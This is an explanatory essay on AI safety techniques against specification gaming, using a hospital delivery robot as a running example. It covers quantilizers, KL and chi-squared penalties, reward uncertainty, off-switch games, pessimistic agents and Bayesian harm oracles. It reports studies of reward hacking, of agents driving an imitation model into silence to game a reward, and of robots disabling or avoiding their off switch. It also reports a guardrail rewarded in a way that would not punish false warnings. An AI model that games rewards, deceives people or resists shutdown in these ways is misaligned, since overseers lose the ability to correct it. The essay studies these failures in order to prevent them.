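Sometimes a guardrail can act only through a person. In a third experiment, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model, and another program had already told it which way to steer. When ReGuard stepped in only at dangerous moments, the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who responded only to urgent warnings, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent, although ReGuard intervened on 72 per cent of the steps. In one case it told this driver to steer "RIGHT immediately" because of the danger ahead. The advice was correct,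 but ReGuard's training rewarded it for avoiding collisions, not for telling the truth. Its failure margin would not have penalised a false warning that moved the driver more effectively.

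## Choosing an action other than the minimum

A guardrail changes the cost or narrows the search, but the robot still takes the remaining plan with the lowest cost. Designers can also leave the cost as it is and change how the robot chooses among plans. The robot crosses the sterile room only because that plan has the lowest stated cost, so a robot that accepted any good enough route might never go in.

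### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best one. A satisficing agent has a threshold c and takes any action with C(a) ≤ c. If the hospital needs the sample within 6 minutes, all four routes meet the threshold, including the one through the sterile room. The robot no longer has to take that route, but it still could.

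The robot's route depends on details that the threshold doesn't specify. A robot that checks the most direct routes first, and stops at the first acceptable one, will cross the sterile room. Yudkowsky argues that an extreme plan can be chosen if even one stage of the machine's reasoning ranks options by some score. For example, the stage that proposes plans might favour those that use the least disk space.

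A satisficer may also hand the choice to a maximiser. Yudkowsky suggests that a simple way to reach an expected score of 0.999 may be to build a second machine that maximises the score, and a machine that only has to meet a threshold has no reason to avoid doing so. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a lot of practical optimisation consists of finding something that can itself search for a solution. For example, a satisficing delivery robot might ask a commercial route-finder for the fastest route and then follow it through the sterile room.

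### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The rule starts with a *base distribution*, B, which gives each action a probability. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, this might be how likely a person is to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by stated cost and keeps the lowest-cost ones until their probabilities under B add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by those probabilities. Taylor calls this agent a *quantilizer*.

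If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, the agent's behaviour approaches the lowest-cost rule, restricted to actions that the base distribution allows. The table shows what the hospital robot does when q is 0.1.

| Action | Stated cost | Harm | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the sterile room | 2 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Weave between people | 4 | 3 | 0.199 | 0.99 |
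| Take the long way round | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wait | 6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Crossing the sterile room takes up 0.001 of the available 0.1, and weaving takes up the other 0.099. Dividing by 0.1 gives the probabilities in the last column. The expected harm is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.47 points, whereas an agent that follows the lowest-cost rule always crosses the sterile room and causes 50.

The quantilizer's main attraction is a guarantee that holds even if nobody knows what the cost leaves out. Let P(a) be the quantilizer's probability for action a. The rule either drops an action or raises its probability by a factor of at most 1/q, so P(a) ≤ B(a)/q. If the harm H(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by H(a) and add up over all the actions:

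`sum of P(a) × H(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of B(a) × H(a)`

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For the robot, the base distribution's expected harm is 0.647 points, so the limit is 6.47 points.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee has a lower expected stated cost. If a rule gave some action a probability above B(a)/q, it would break the guarantee whenever all the harm came from that action, and designers who don't know where the harm is can't exclude this. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore keep P(a) at or below B(a)/q for every action. A quantilizer minimises expected stated cost within this limit by giving the lowest-cost actions as much probability as the limit allows.

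A quantilizer can also avoid the satisficer's tendency to delegate to a maximiser. MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If a trusted person would almost never hand the decision to a maximiser, the quantilizer rarely will either.

A limit on harm doesn't make the quantilizer a good choice, though. The robot in the table has an average true cost of 7.45 points, while a robot that copied the base distribution would average 5.85. With q at 0.6, the quantilizer does slightly better than copying, at 5.74. But to find that value of q, the designers would have to know the harm of each route, and then they could have included that harm in the cost.

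### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that harm is never negative, which means that the cost never leaves out anything good. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out what happens when it does. If an action's hidden benefit can be as large as c, and the base distribution's expected harm is k, the limit becomes

`expected harm ≤ (k + (1 − q) × c) / q`

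With hidden benefits of up to 10 points, the robot's limit rises from 6.47 to about 96. This is because some of a trusted person's actions may have large hidden harms that are cancelled out on average by the large hidden benefits of others, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. MIRI lists this among the method's weaknesses.

Carey shows that if hidden benefits have no limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are limited, the guarantee holds as long as the base distribution's average harm is small, no matter how harmful a single action could be. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building these agents, is therefore not quite right to say that the guarantee needs an upper limit on each action's hidden harm.

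Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score to maximise. He trained them on recordings of people playing, using 901 for a car that had to get out of a valley, 3,835 for a hopping robot and 380 for a pinball game. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent exploited the flaw in each task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill because its score rewarded being far to the right. The hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers.

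The quantilizers beat these agents in all three tasks. Plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in the car and pinball tasks, and a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01. This result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Taylor's guarantee applied only to the pinball task, and Carey notes that his quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and learned only an approximation of the right behaviour. Still, the tests leave open whether quantilizing is usually worth the extra effort when designers could just copy the demonstrations.

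### Where the base distribution comes from

Nobody can write down how likely a sensible porter is to take each of 95 trillion plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on what people do. For example, designers could ask a language model to describe how a good person would carry out a task, generate many descriptions and keep the one that scores best.

This is best-of-n sampling, the method whose results got worse with too many candidates. It has a version of Taylor's limit. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n × B(a), so the expected harm is at most n times that of the base distribution. With 10 samples, the robot's expected harm would be about 3.15, slightly below the quantilizer's. With 1,000 samples, the limit would be 647 points, which is too high to offer any protection.

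The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes it more capable also makes it more dangerous. A model asked for a good biologist's plan might describe someone who only believes they are good. If the designers generate enough plans, the model may write one in the role of a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Selecting the best of a million plans also requires generating all million, although it narrows the choice only as much as answering about 20 yes-or-no questions would.

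One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than machines that search without a model, not safer than the model they sample from. The same commenter thinks that filtering matters less than whether the training data was safe, and that a second model could learn from the filtered plans to save computing time. However, a commenter in Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

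A base distribution doesn't have to come from people. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those where it saw a high reward. If only a small fraction of states give false rewards, the agent loses little on average. But this won't work in the hospital, because the robot would have to cross the sterile room once to visit every state.

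### Many choices in a row

Taylor's limit applies to a single choice. Suppose a porter leaves a trolley in front of a fire exit on one delivery in a hundred. Over two deliveries to different floors, the porter would block both exits one time in 10,000. A robot that quantilizes each delivery separately, with q at 0.1, could block each exit one time in ten and both one time in a hundred. If the serious harm comes from blocking both at once, it could become 100 times as likely, even though the limit for each choice is 10 times.

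The original limit still holds if the harm of a series is the sum of the harms of its parts, but this can be a dangerous assumption. For example, an AI might buy or sell one share every minute while a computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the result as a program. If the base distribution gives buying and selling equal chances, decisions drawn from it would almost never produce a working program of any substantial length. But an AI that is allowed to double the probability of each decision can write any program it likes.

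Designers can avoid this by quantilizing the whole series at once, but they lose performance. Suppose the agent makes two choices, and the score for each is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, with higher scores being better. If the agent samples from the best eighth of actions each time, the average total is 1.875, and the probability of a given pair of actions can rise 64-fold. If it samples from the best eighth of all pairs, the probability can rise only eightfold, but the average total falls to 1.67.

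This is a serious problem for LeCun's design because his planner chooses again after every few movements. With q at 0.1 and 100 choices in a delivery, the combined factor is 10^100. The designers would have to apply the limit to the whole delivery, and arguably to the robot's whole working life.

### What the agent can no longer do

The limit applies to good outcomes as well. If a trusted person would find a cure for a disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will find it at most once in 100 million tries. To make success likely, the designers would have to set q near one in a billion. The rule would then offer no protection against any disaster that is as likely as the cure under the base distribution.

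So quantilizers suit tasks where people already do well quite often, which designers can sometimes arrange. Suppose the hospital opens its staff lift to porters, who then use it for 20 per cent of deliveries instead of waiting. The lift takes 3 minutes and harms nobody. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 will now take the lift 99 per cent of the time and still cross the sterile room the other 1 per cent. Its average true cost is 3.49 points, compared with 5.25 for imitation.

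### Softer selection and the KL penalty

A gentler rule never cuts any action off completely. It chooses each action with probability

`P*(a) = B(a) × exp(−β × C(a)) / Z`

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0, the agent copies the base distribution. As β increases, probability shifts towards the actions with lower stated costs.

This rule is the exact solution to a common problem in training language models. Developers want a model to score well without drifting too far from a base model, so they charge it for the drift. They usually measure the drift by the *KL divergence*:

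`KL(P‖B) = sum of P(a) × ln(P(a) / B(a))`

KL(P‖B) is zero when P and B are the same. The distribution that minimises an agent's average stated cost plus KL(P‖B)/β is P*. Taking logarithms in the formula for P* gives C(a) = (ln B(a) − ln P*(a) − ln Z)/β. Substituting this into the total gives KL(P‖P*)/β plus a constant, which is smallest when P equals P*.

| β | Chance of crossing the sterile room | Expected harm |
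|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 17% | 10.6 |
| 3 | 65% | 33.3 |
| 4 | 94% | 46.9 |

At β = 1, the robot does less harm than the quantilizer did, but at β = 3 it usually crosses the sterile room. Designers who tuned β by watching ordinary deliveries would need to be careful, because the behaviour changes quickly as β rises.

LeCun's lower bound on the cost limits how much the rule can raise an action's probability, and without one there might be no limit. If no cost is below zero, the probability can rise by at most a factor of exp(β × the base distribution's average cost). For the robot, this factor is about 181 at β = 1, which is a loose limit because it is ten times the actual increase for the sterile room.

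### When a small divergence allows a large harm

A KL penalty can be small even when an agent makes a rare disaster much more likely. Suppose the base distribution causes a disaster one time in a million. An agent that raises this probability to one in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 could not raise the probability above one in 100,000.

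*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a measured reward that is the sum of the true value and an error. It proves that if the error has heavy tails, some policies have a very high average reward and diverge very little from the base policy, but are no better than the base policy in true value.

The construction moves a little probability to extremely high rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is t^−2.5, and an agent raises it to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, however large t is. The divergence is about 0.12 when t is 1,000 and about 0.0002 when t is a million. The agent behaves normally nearly all the time, but very rarely does something whose score is so high that it is almost certainly an error.

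A cost that cannot fall below zero rules this out, because the reward, −C, then cannot exceed zero. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the problem, but warn that the bound may misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading machine with capped rewards has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

More encouragingly, they also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error has light tails and is independent of the true value. Independence is essential. Suppose the true value is normally distributed, and only options within one standard deviation of the average have any error. Selecting hard enough on the measured reward will then pick options with near-average true value, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased.

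To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 written by a chatbot. Most of the results looked light-tailed. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have added 13.35 units of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, although a stronger search might find worse strings. It doesn't explain why other researchers have seen true scores fall under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value aren't independent.

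### When the base distribution is an imitation

A KL penalty keeps the agent close to the base distribution, which may itself be a poor copy of the people the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this matters. (Stuart Russell, who argued against LeCun in 2019 along with Bengio, is another co-author.)

Suppose porters never cross the sterile room, but a model trained on their deliveries gives crossing it a probability of one in a thousand. A robot that always crosses the room then has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the model, but an infinite divergence from the porters themselves. The model can assign this probability and still be a very good imitation in the usual sense, because training penalises it far more for ruling out things that people do than for allowing things they don't.

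Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is especially bad in new situations. They study an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of what people have done, and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that predicts the same behaviour until some new event, then switches to pursuing the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs, because the event has never happened. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

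An agent can therefore wait for a new event and then follow a plan with nearly the highest possible reward. The penalty depends on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the goal, and it doesn't grow with the length of the plan. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. The hospital robot's new door pass would be another such event.

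No real system is an ideal imitator, so a further experiment used Mixtral, a language model released in December 2023. One copy played a student. The agent, trained from another copy, played the teacher and got a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. Each conversation had a fixed total KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20.

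With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student was silent too. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. Further silence used almost none of it, because the base model predicted that the pattern would continue. With a budget of 10, the agent also moved towards silence, but less successfully. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's transcripts over the agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons with a budget of 20, and in 85 per cent with a budget of 10.

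A budget of 10 lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence even that often. They also found that longer conversations didn't dilute the effect. Silences became more frequent at the larger budget, so Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers watch the total divergence instead of the average per word. They discarded one of the seven training runs because the agent had learned too little. The experiment supports the claim that agents can steer an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's, but it doesn't show that the highest-reward plans are usually simple, which the theory also requires.

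Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers several plausible explanations of people's behaviour and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the true explanation is among them, an action that people would never take gets a probability of zero, so the agent can't take it under any finite budget. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute this efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

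### A stricter measure of distance

Designers can also keep the penalty and replace the KL divergence with one that treats large increases in probability more severely. The *chi-squared divergence* is

`χ²(P‖B) = sum of P(a)² / B(a) − 1`

The table compares the two for an agent that raises the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster.

| New chance of the disaster | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
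|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Certain | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

Limiting chi-squared divergence limits expected harm. Expected harm can exceed the base distribution's by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of harm under the base distribution, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the robot, that standard deviation is about 1.97 points. If the designers keep χ² at or below 1, expected harm can't exceed about 2.61 points.

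Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors build on this in the 2025 version of *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. If optimisation raises the proxy by p standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

`(p − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r`

standard deviations. With r at 0.8, χ² at 1 and p at 0.9, the true reward is sure to rise by at least 0.375. If χ² is 4 and p is 1.1, the formula gives a negative number, so the true reward might fall.

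They apply the measure to how often a policy reaches each state rather than to its individual actions. The robot can enter the sterile room with one unusual turn and then drive normally, so comparing states would count all the time it spends there, whereas comparing actions would count only the turn. In experiments in four settings, including the training of a language model, their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness when applied to states, which is a reason to change both the divergence and what it is applied to.

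Audrey Huang and co-authors take a similar approach to best-of-n sampling in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). They prove that best-of-n can work as well as any method if the base model produces good answers often enough and the designers choose n well, but that it leads to reward hacking when n is too large. Their alternative generates many answers and accepts or rejects each one at random, with probabilities that limit the chi-squared divergence. They prove that its results don't get worse as the number of samples grows, so designers no longer have to make the difficult choice of n.

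Neither method can make up for a bad base distribution. If an imitator assigns a probability of one in a thousand to crossing the sterile room, always crossing it has a chi-squared divergence of 999, compared with a KL divergence of 6.9. This is a much stronger deterrent, but if porters never cross the room, the divergence should be infinite.

### Whether to search for the best score at all

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, objects to a design that all these rules share, in which one part of the machine proposes plans, another grades them, and the machine looks for plans with good grades. Turner thinks designers shouldn't build agents that search for whatever a grader scores best, because such a search also favours plans that the grader overrates. A softer rule makes the search less intense but gives the agent no reason to avoid those plans.

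Turner illustrates this with his brother, whom he wants to be happy by his brother's own standards. Turner's idea of those standards must contain errors. If every error in a goal led to disaster under strong optimisation, becoming much more intelligent would lead him to ruin his brother's life. He doesn't believe it would. He accepts that if he rated an enormous number of plans and took the top one, the result might be worse than doing nothing. But he already knows this, so he wouldn't choose that way.

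Turner expects Yudkowsky to reply that evolution took a very long time to build people's concern for their relatives, and that an AI would have no such history. He answers that evolution explains where the mechanism came from but not how it works, so people might still learn to build something like it. He also expects Yudkowsky to reply that greater intelligence would turn an agent's messy motives into a single goal, which the agent would then maximise. Turner regards this as an assertion without an argument.

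A better reason for doubt is Demski and Garrabrant's warning that any search over a rich enough set of possibilities can turn up things that do their own optimising. Training is a search of this kind, so designers who leave out the grader might still end up with an agent that contains one. Turner's evidence is also limited, since nobody has watched a person become vastly more intelligent, and his confidence about what he would do if he did comes from introspection.

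The objection applies fully to LeCun's planner, in which the cost module is the grader and the actor searches for plans to which that module assigns a low cost. LeCun could remove the search by relying on the policy module, but then the guardrails would no longer check each plan.

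## Treating the cost itself as uncertain

Quantilizers and drift penalties change how the robot picks a route, but the robot still scores every route with one cost and treats that cost as correct. Designers could instead have it consider several *candidate costs* and assign each a probability of being the true one.

Suppose the first candidate is minutes plus the penalty for passing close to people, and the second adds 10 points to that for entering the sterile room. The table shows the results if the second candidate has a probability of 0.2.

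| Action | First candidate | Second candidate | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Take the long way round | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weave between people | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross the sterile room | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

If the second candidate has probability p, the average cost of crossing the sterile room is 2 + 10p, and a robot that minimises average cost crosses it unless p is above 0.3. A robot that minimises the worst-case cost takes the long way round however small p is. If no candidate includes a penalty for entering the sterile room, both robots go through it.

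### Average against worst case

Averaging several possible costs achieves less than it seems to, because the average is itself a cost. A robot that minimises it behaves exactly like a robot given that one cost with no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make this point about rewards in *Inverse Reward Design* and choose a worst-case rule instead. Averaging matters more if the robot can learn about the true cost before it acts.

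The worst-case rule also has problems, because one absurd candidate can determine the robot's choice. If a candidate with a one-in-a-million probability gives the long way round a cost of 1,000, the robot rejects that route.

The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Suppose we add 10 to the cost of every route under the first candidate. This doesn't change how either candidate ranks the routes or which route the average rule picks. But the worst-case cost of the long way round rises to 15, while the sterile room's stays at 12, so the worst-case robot crosses the room. Designers can prevent this by measuring each route against a fixed alternative, such as waiting. The sterile room is then 4 points better than waiting under one candidate and 6 points worse under the other, while the long way round is 1 point better under both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference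 points and got the best results with the average behaviour from training, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

There are also rules in between. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one by imagining an adversary who may shift probability towards the worse candidates but pays for the KL divergence. In terms of costs, the robot minimises

`m × ln(average of exp(C(a) / m))`

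A very large m gives the average rule, and a very small m gives the worst-case rule. When m is 5, the robot avoids the sterile room if p is above about 13 per cent. This threshold falls to 2.4 per cent when m is 2 and to about 0.09 per cent when m is 1.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against the worst of the possible true rewards, and reports better worst-case results and more stability than earlier methods. The worst-case improvement is expected, since the policies were trained for it, but the results show that the approach is workable in several environments.

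### Inverse reward design

All these rules depend on having the right candidates. *Inverse Reward Design* generates them by treating the stated reward as evidence of what the designers want, and only about the situations they had in mind when they wrote it. The method assumes that designers tend to choose a cost that leads to good behaviour in training:

`P(stated cost | true cost) ∝ exp(−s × average true cost of the resulting behaviour in training)`

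The value of s is higher when the robot assumes its designers are more skilled. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true cost.

Suppose the designers tested the robot on a floor with no sterile room. The cost they stated would have worked equally well there whether they meant entering a sterile room to add 0, 10 or 50 points. The robot can't tell which they meant, so it treats all three as possible, and the worst-case rule keeps it out of the room.

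Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but the test maps are 5 per cent lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that optimised the reward as written often drove through the lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided it. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test, lava produced the target reading on one and the grass reading on the other. The robot using the combined method tended to head for a target that gave the target reading on both sensors.

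Those robots could detect lava directly, which made the problem easier. In a harder version, the robot got 50 numbers for each square and had no lava detector, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The method still worked about as well, but it did much worse when the designer first ran a classifier that had to label every square as one of the three known types. The robot then had to infer the designer's wishes from plans made on already labelled terrain, which made it harder to work out what to be unsure about. This matters for LeCun's design, in which the cost can depend only on what the world model's representation keeps. If that representation records a sterile room as an ordinary one, the robot's uncertainty about the cost can't cover the difference.

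The method has other limits. The prior has to give some probability to a cost close to the true one. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, not only bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a giant pot of gold as an example of a good thing it would avoid. The hospital robot would avoid the staff lift for the same reason, unless it could ask somebody about it.

### A robot that lets people switch it off

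*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a related model in which a robot can ask before acting. The robot's goal is to serve a person, but it is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

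Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 4 points to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points on average. If the person knows whether the action is harmful and decides rationally, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average, because the person will stop the action whenever it is harmful. The robot therefore does better by waiting and not disabling its off switch.

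The paper proves in general that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the robot free information, and an agent that maximises expected value never lowers its expected value by getting free information before choosing.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 3.2 − 5.2e, so the robot waits only if e is below about 38 per cent. If the robot is 98 per cent sure that the action is good, it waits only if e is below about 5 per cent. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about the action's value is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

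`σ² × R − |μ| × P(correction)`

where R measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and a correction is a decision to overrule the robot's best guess. As σ² falls, the incentive falls with it. Designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain than it should be, because it then produces less value, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more options.

Some of this may not hold under weaker assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even that may not be enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot with private information may avoid shutdown even when it serves a perfectly rational person. For example, if the robot knows that the hospital has decommissioned the sterile room but can't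 tell the person, it does better by not asking.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The first reason matters for cautious designs because the usual argument that free information is worth having assumes that the robot chooses the option with the best average outcome. In the example above, a robot that judges options by their worst case won't act at once, but it has no reason to prefer asking to switching itself off, since both have a worst-case value of 0.

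### When the uncertainty is wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which they are wrong. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 points, with equal probability, depending on a fact about the person. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 54 instead of −50.

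A robot with this error thinks the risky action is better whatever the fact turns out to be, so nothing the person does can change its choice. In 5 per cent of all cases it does 50 points of damage, which lowers the average by 2.5. Every other case is worth at most 2 points, so people would be better off without the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the robot expects at least 2 points from carrying on and so ignores the instruction to switch off.

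If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the average value rises to 0.9. But if the robot can take a path where nobody can press the switch, it takes that path. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts itself down even when it has no fault. If the reward exactly matches the value the robot expects from continuing, it will still avoid the switch for a trivial gain.

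Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on the robot's beliefs being right, because people need the switch most when something else in the robot has gone wrong. He prefers a small shutdown module whose code people can verify. This seems right, although the robot must also have no reason to remove the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar view. It argues that no single reward can guarantee all the properties people want from a robot that accepts correction, and it ranks separate safety rewards above the task reward. This approach doesn't require the robot to be uncertain, but it protects people only from harms that the safety rewards cover.

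### Pessimism and a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that avoids new kinds of disaster without anyone having to list them. The agent starts with a very large set of world models that each predict observations and a reward between 0 and 1, and it updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

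Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who might be a person. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's calculated value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

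The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor picks the action, is at least

`1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)`

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and c is that model's prior probability divided by w. Both models make the same predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can change the ratio of their probabilities. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set the agent considers, so the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent therefore either does something else or asks the mentor.

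If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because it gives the agent evidence for the true model.

Although an agent could exploit models like this to undermine the KL penalty, they protect people here because the agent takes the worst case among the models into account.

If porters never cross the sterile room, a sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably never cross it either, even if nobody had told it that the room matters. It would also avoid the staff lift until a porter used it. But if porters often weave, pessimism about new events gives the robot no reason to stop weaving.

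Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, the agent learns to choose the larger one more often.

These results require the true world and the mentor to be among the agent's models, observed rewards to stay above some positive minimum, and E to be simple enough for the world models to detect. The results on performance and requests for help give no indication of how long the agent takes to achieve them. The method is practical only for very simple sets of models, so designers would have to approximate it, and nobody has shown that the guarantee would still hold for an approximation.

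Some recent evidence gives reason to be cautious about the approximations. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that first learn conservatively from fixed data, staying close to a reference model, and then continue to learn online. In some cases, more conservative training made later reward hacking worse. This is evidence against assuming that a cautious start leads to safe behaviour later, although it doesn't test Cohen and Hutter's agent, which stays pessimistic while it acts.

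### Bounding the probability of harm

A machine can also use several theories to check another machine's plans. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. An action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks so.

Some theories will predict implausible harms, so the oracle has to leave some theories out. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the real chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories the oracle keeps.

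Suppose the robot proposes a route, and the oracle has three theories about it.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.87 per cent, so an oracle that used the average and a limit of 1 per cent would allow the route. With α at 0.05, the oracle keeps A and B and rejects the route, because B's estimate of 2 per cent is over the limit. With α at 0.005, it also keeps C, and the oracle's estimate rises to 60 per cent. If the true theory's prior is 1 per cent and the designers want 95 per cent confidence, α has to be below 0.0005.

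Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that paid out rewards but exploded, ending the game, if a reward exceeded a threshold. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 turns with each guardrail. With a low α, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned very little. With a high α, it rejected very little and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

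The experiment doesn't show that the cautious oracle is better in practice than simple averaging, but it does show how quickly small risks add up when an agent tolerates them. If every action carries a 10 per cent risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns is about 93 per cent.

The oracle also needs data about harm, which raises a harder problem. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the records fail, the evidence starts to favour the second theory, which is the wrong one. With a low enough α, the oracle still considers both theories until the first failure, so it could at least warn people about a plan to tamper with the records.

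In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes plans for the Scientist AI, an oracle with no goals that would block other machines' actions if they were likely to cause harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the oracle should also reject some questions whose premises are extremely improbable, because its estimates are unreliable in those cases.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that such a predictor can be accurate and safe if its answers depend only on its prior, its data and the models it considers, and not on their consequences. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, says the argument is formal, rests on assumptions and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. Leaving out those mistakes is a serious gap for a guardrail on a planner, because the planner's search may well find them.

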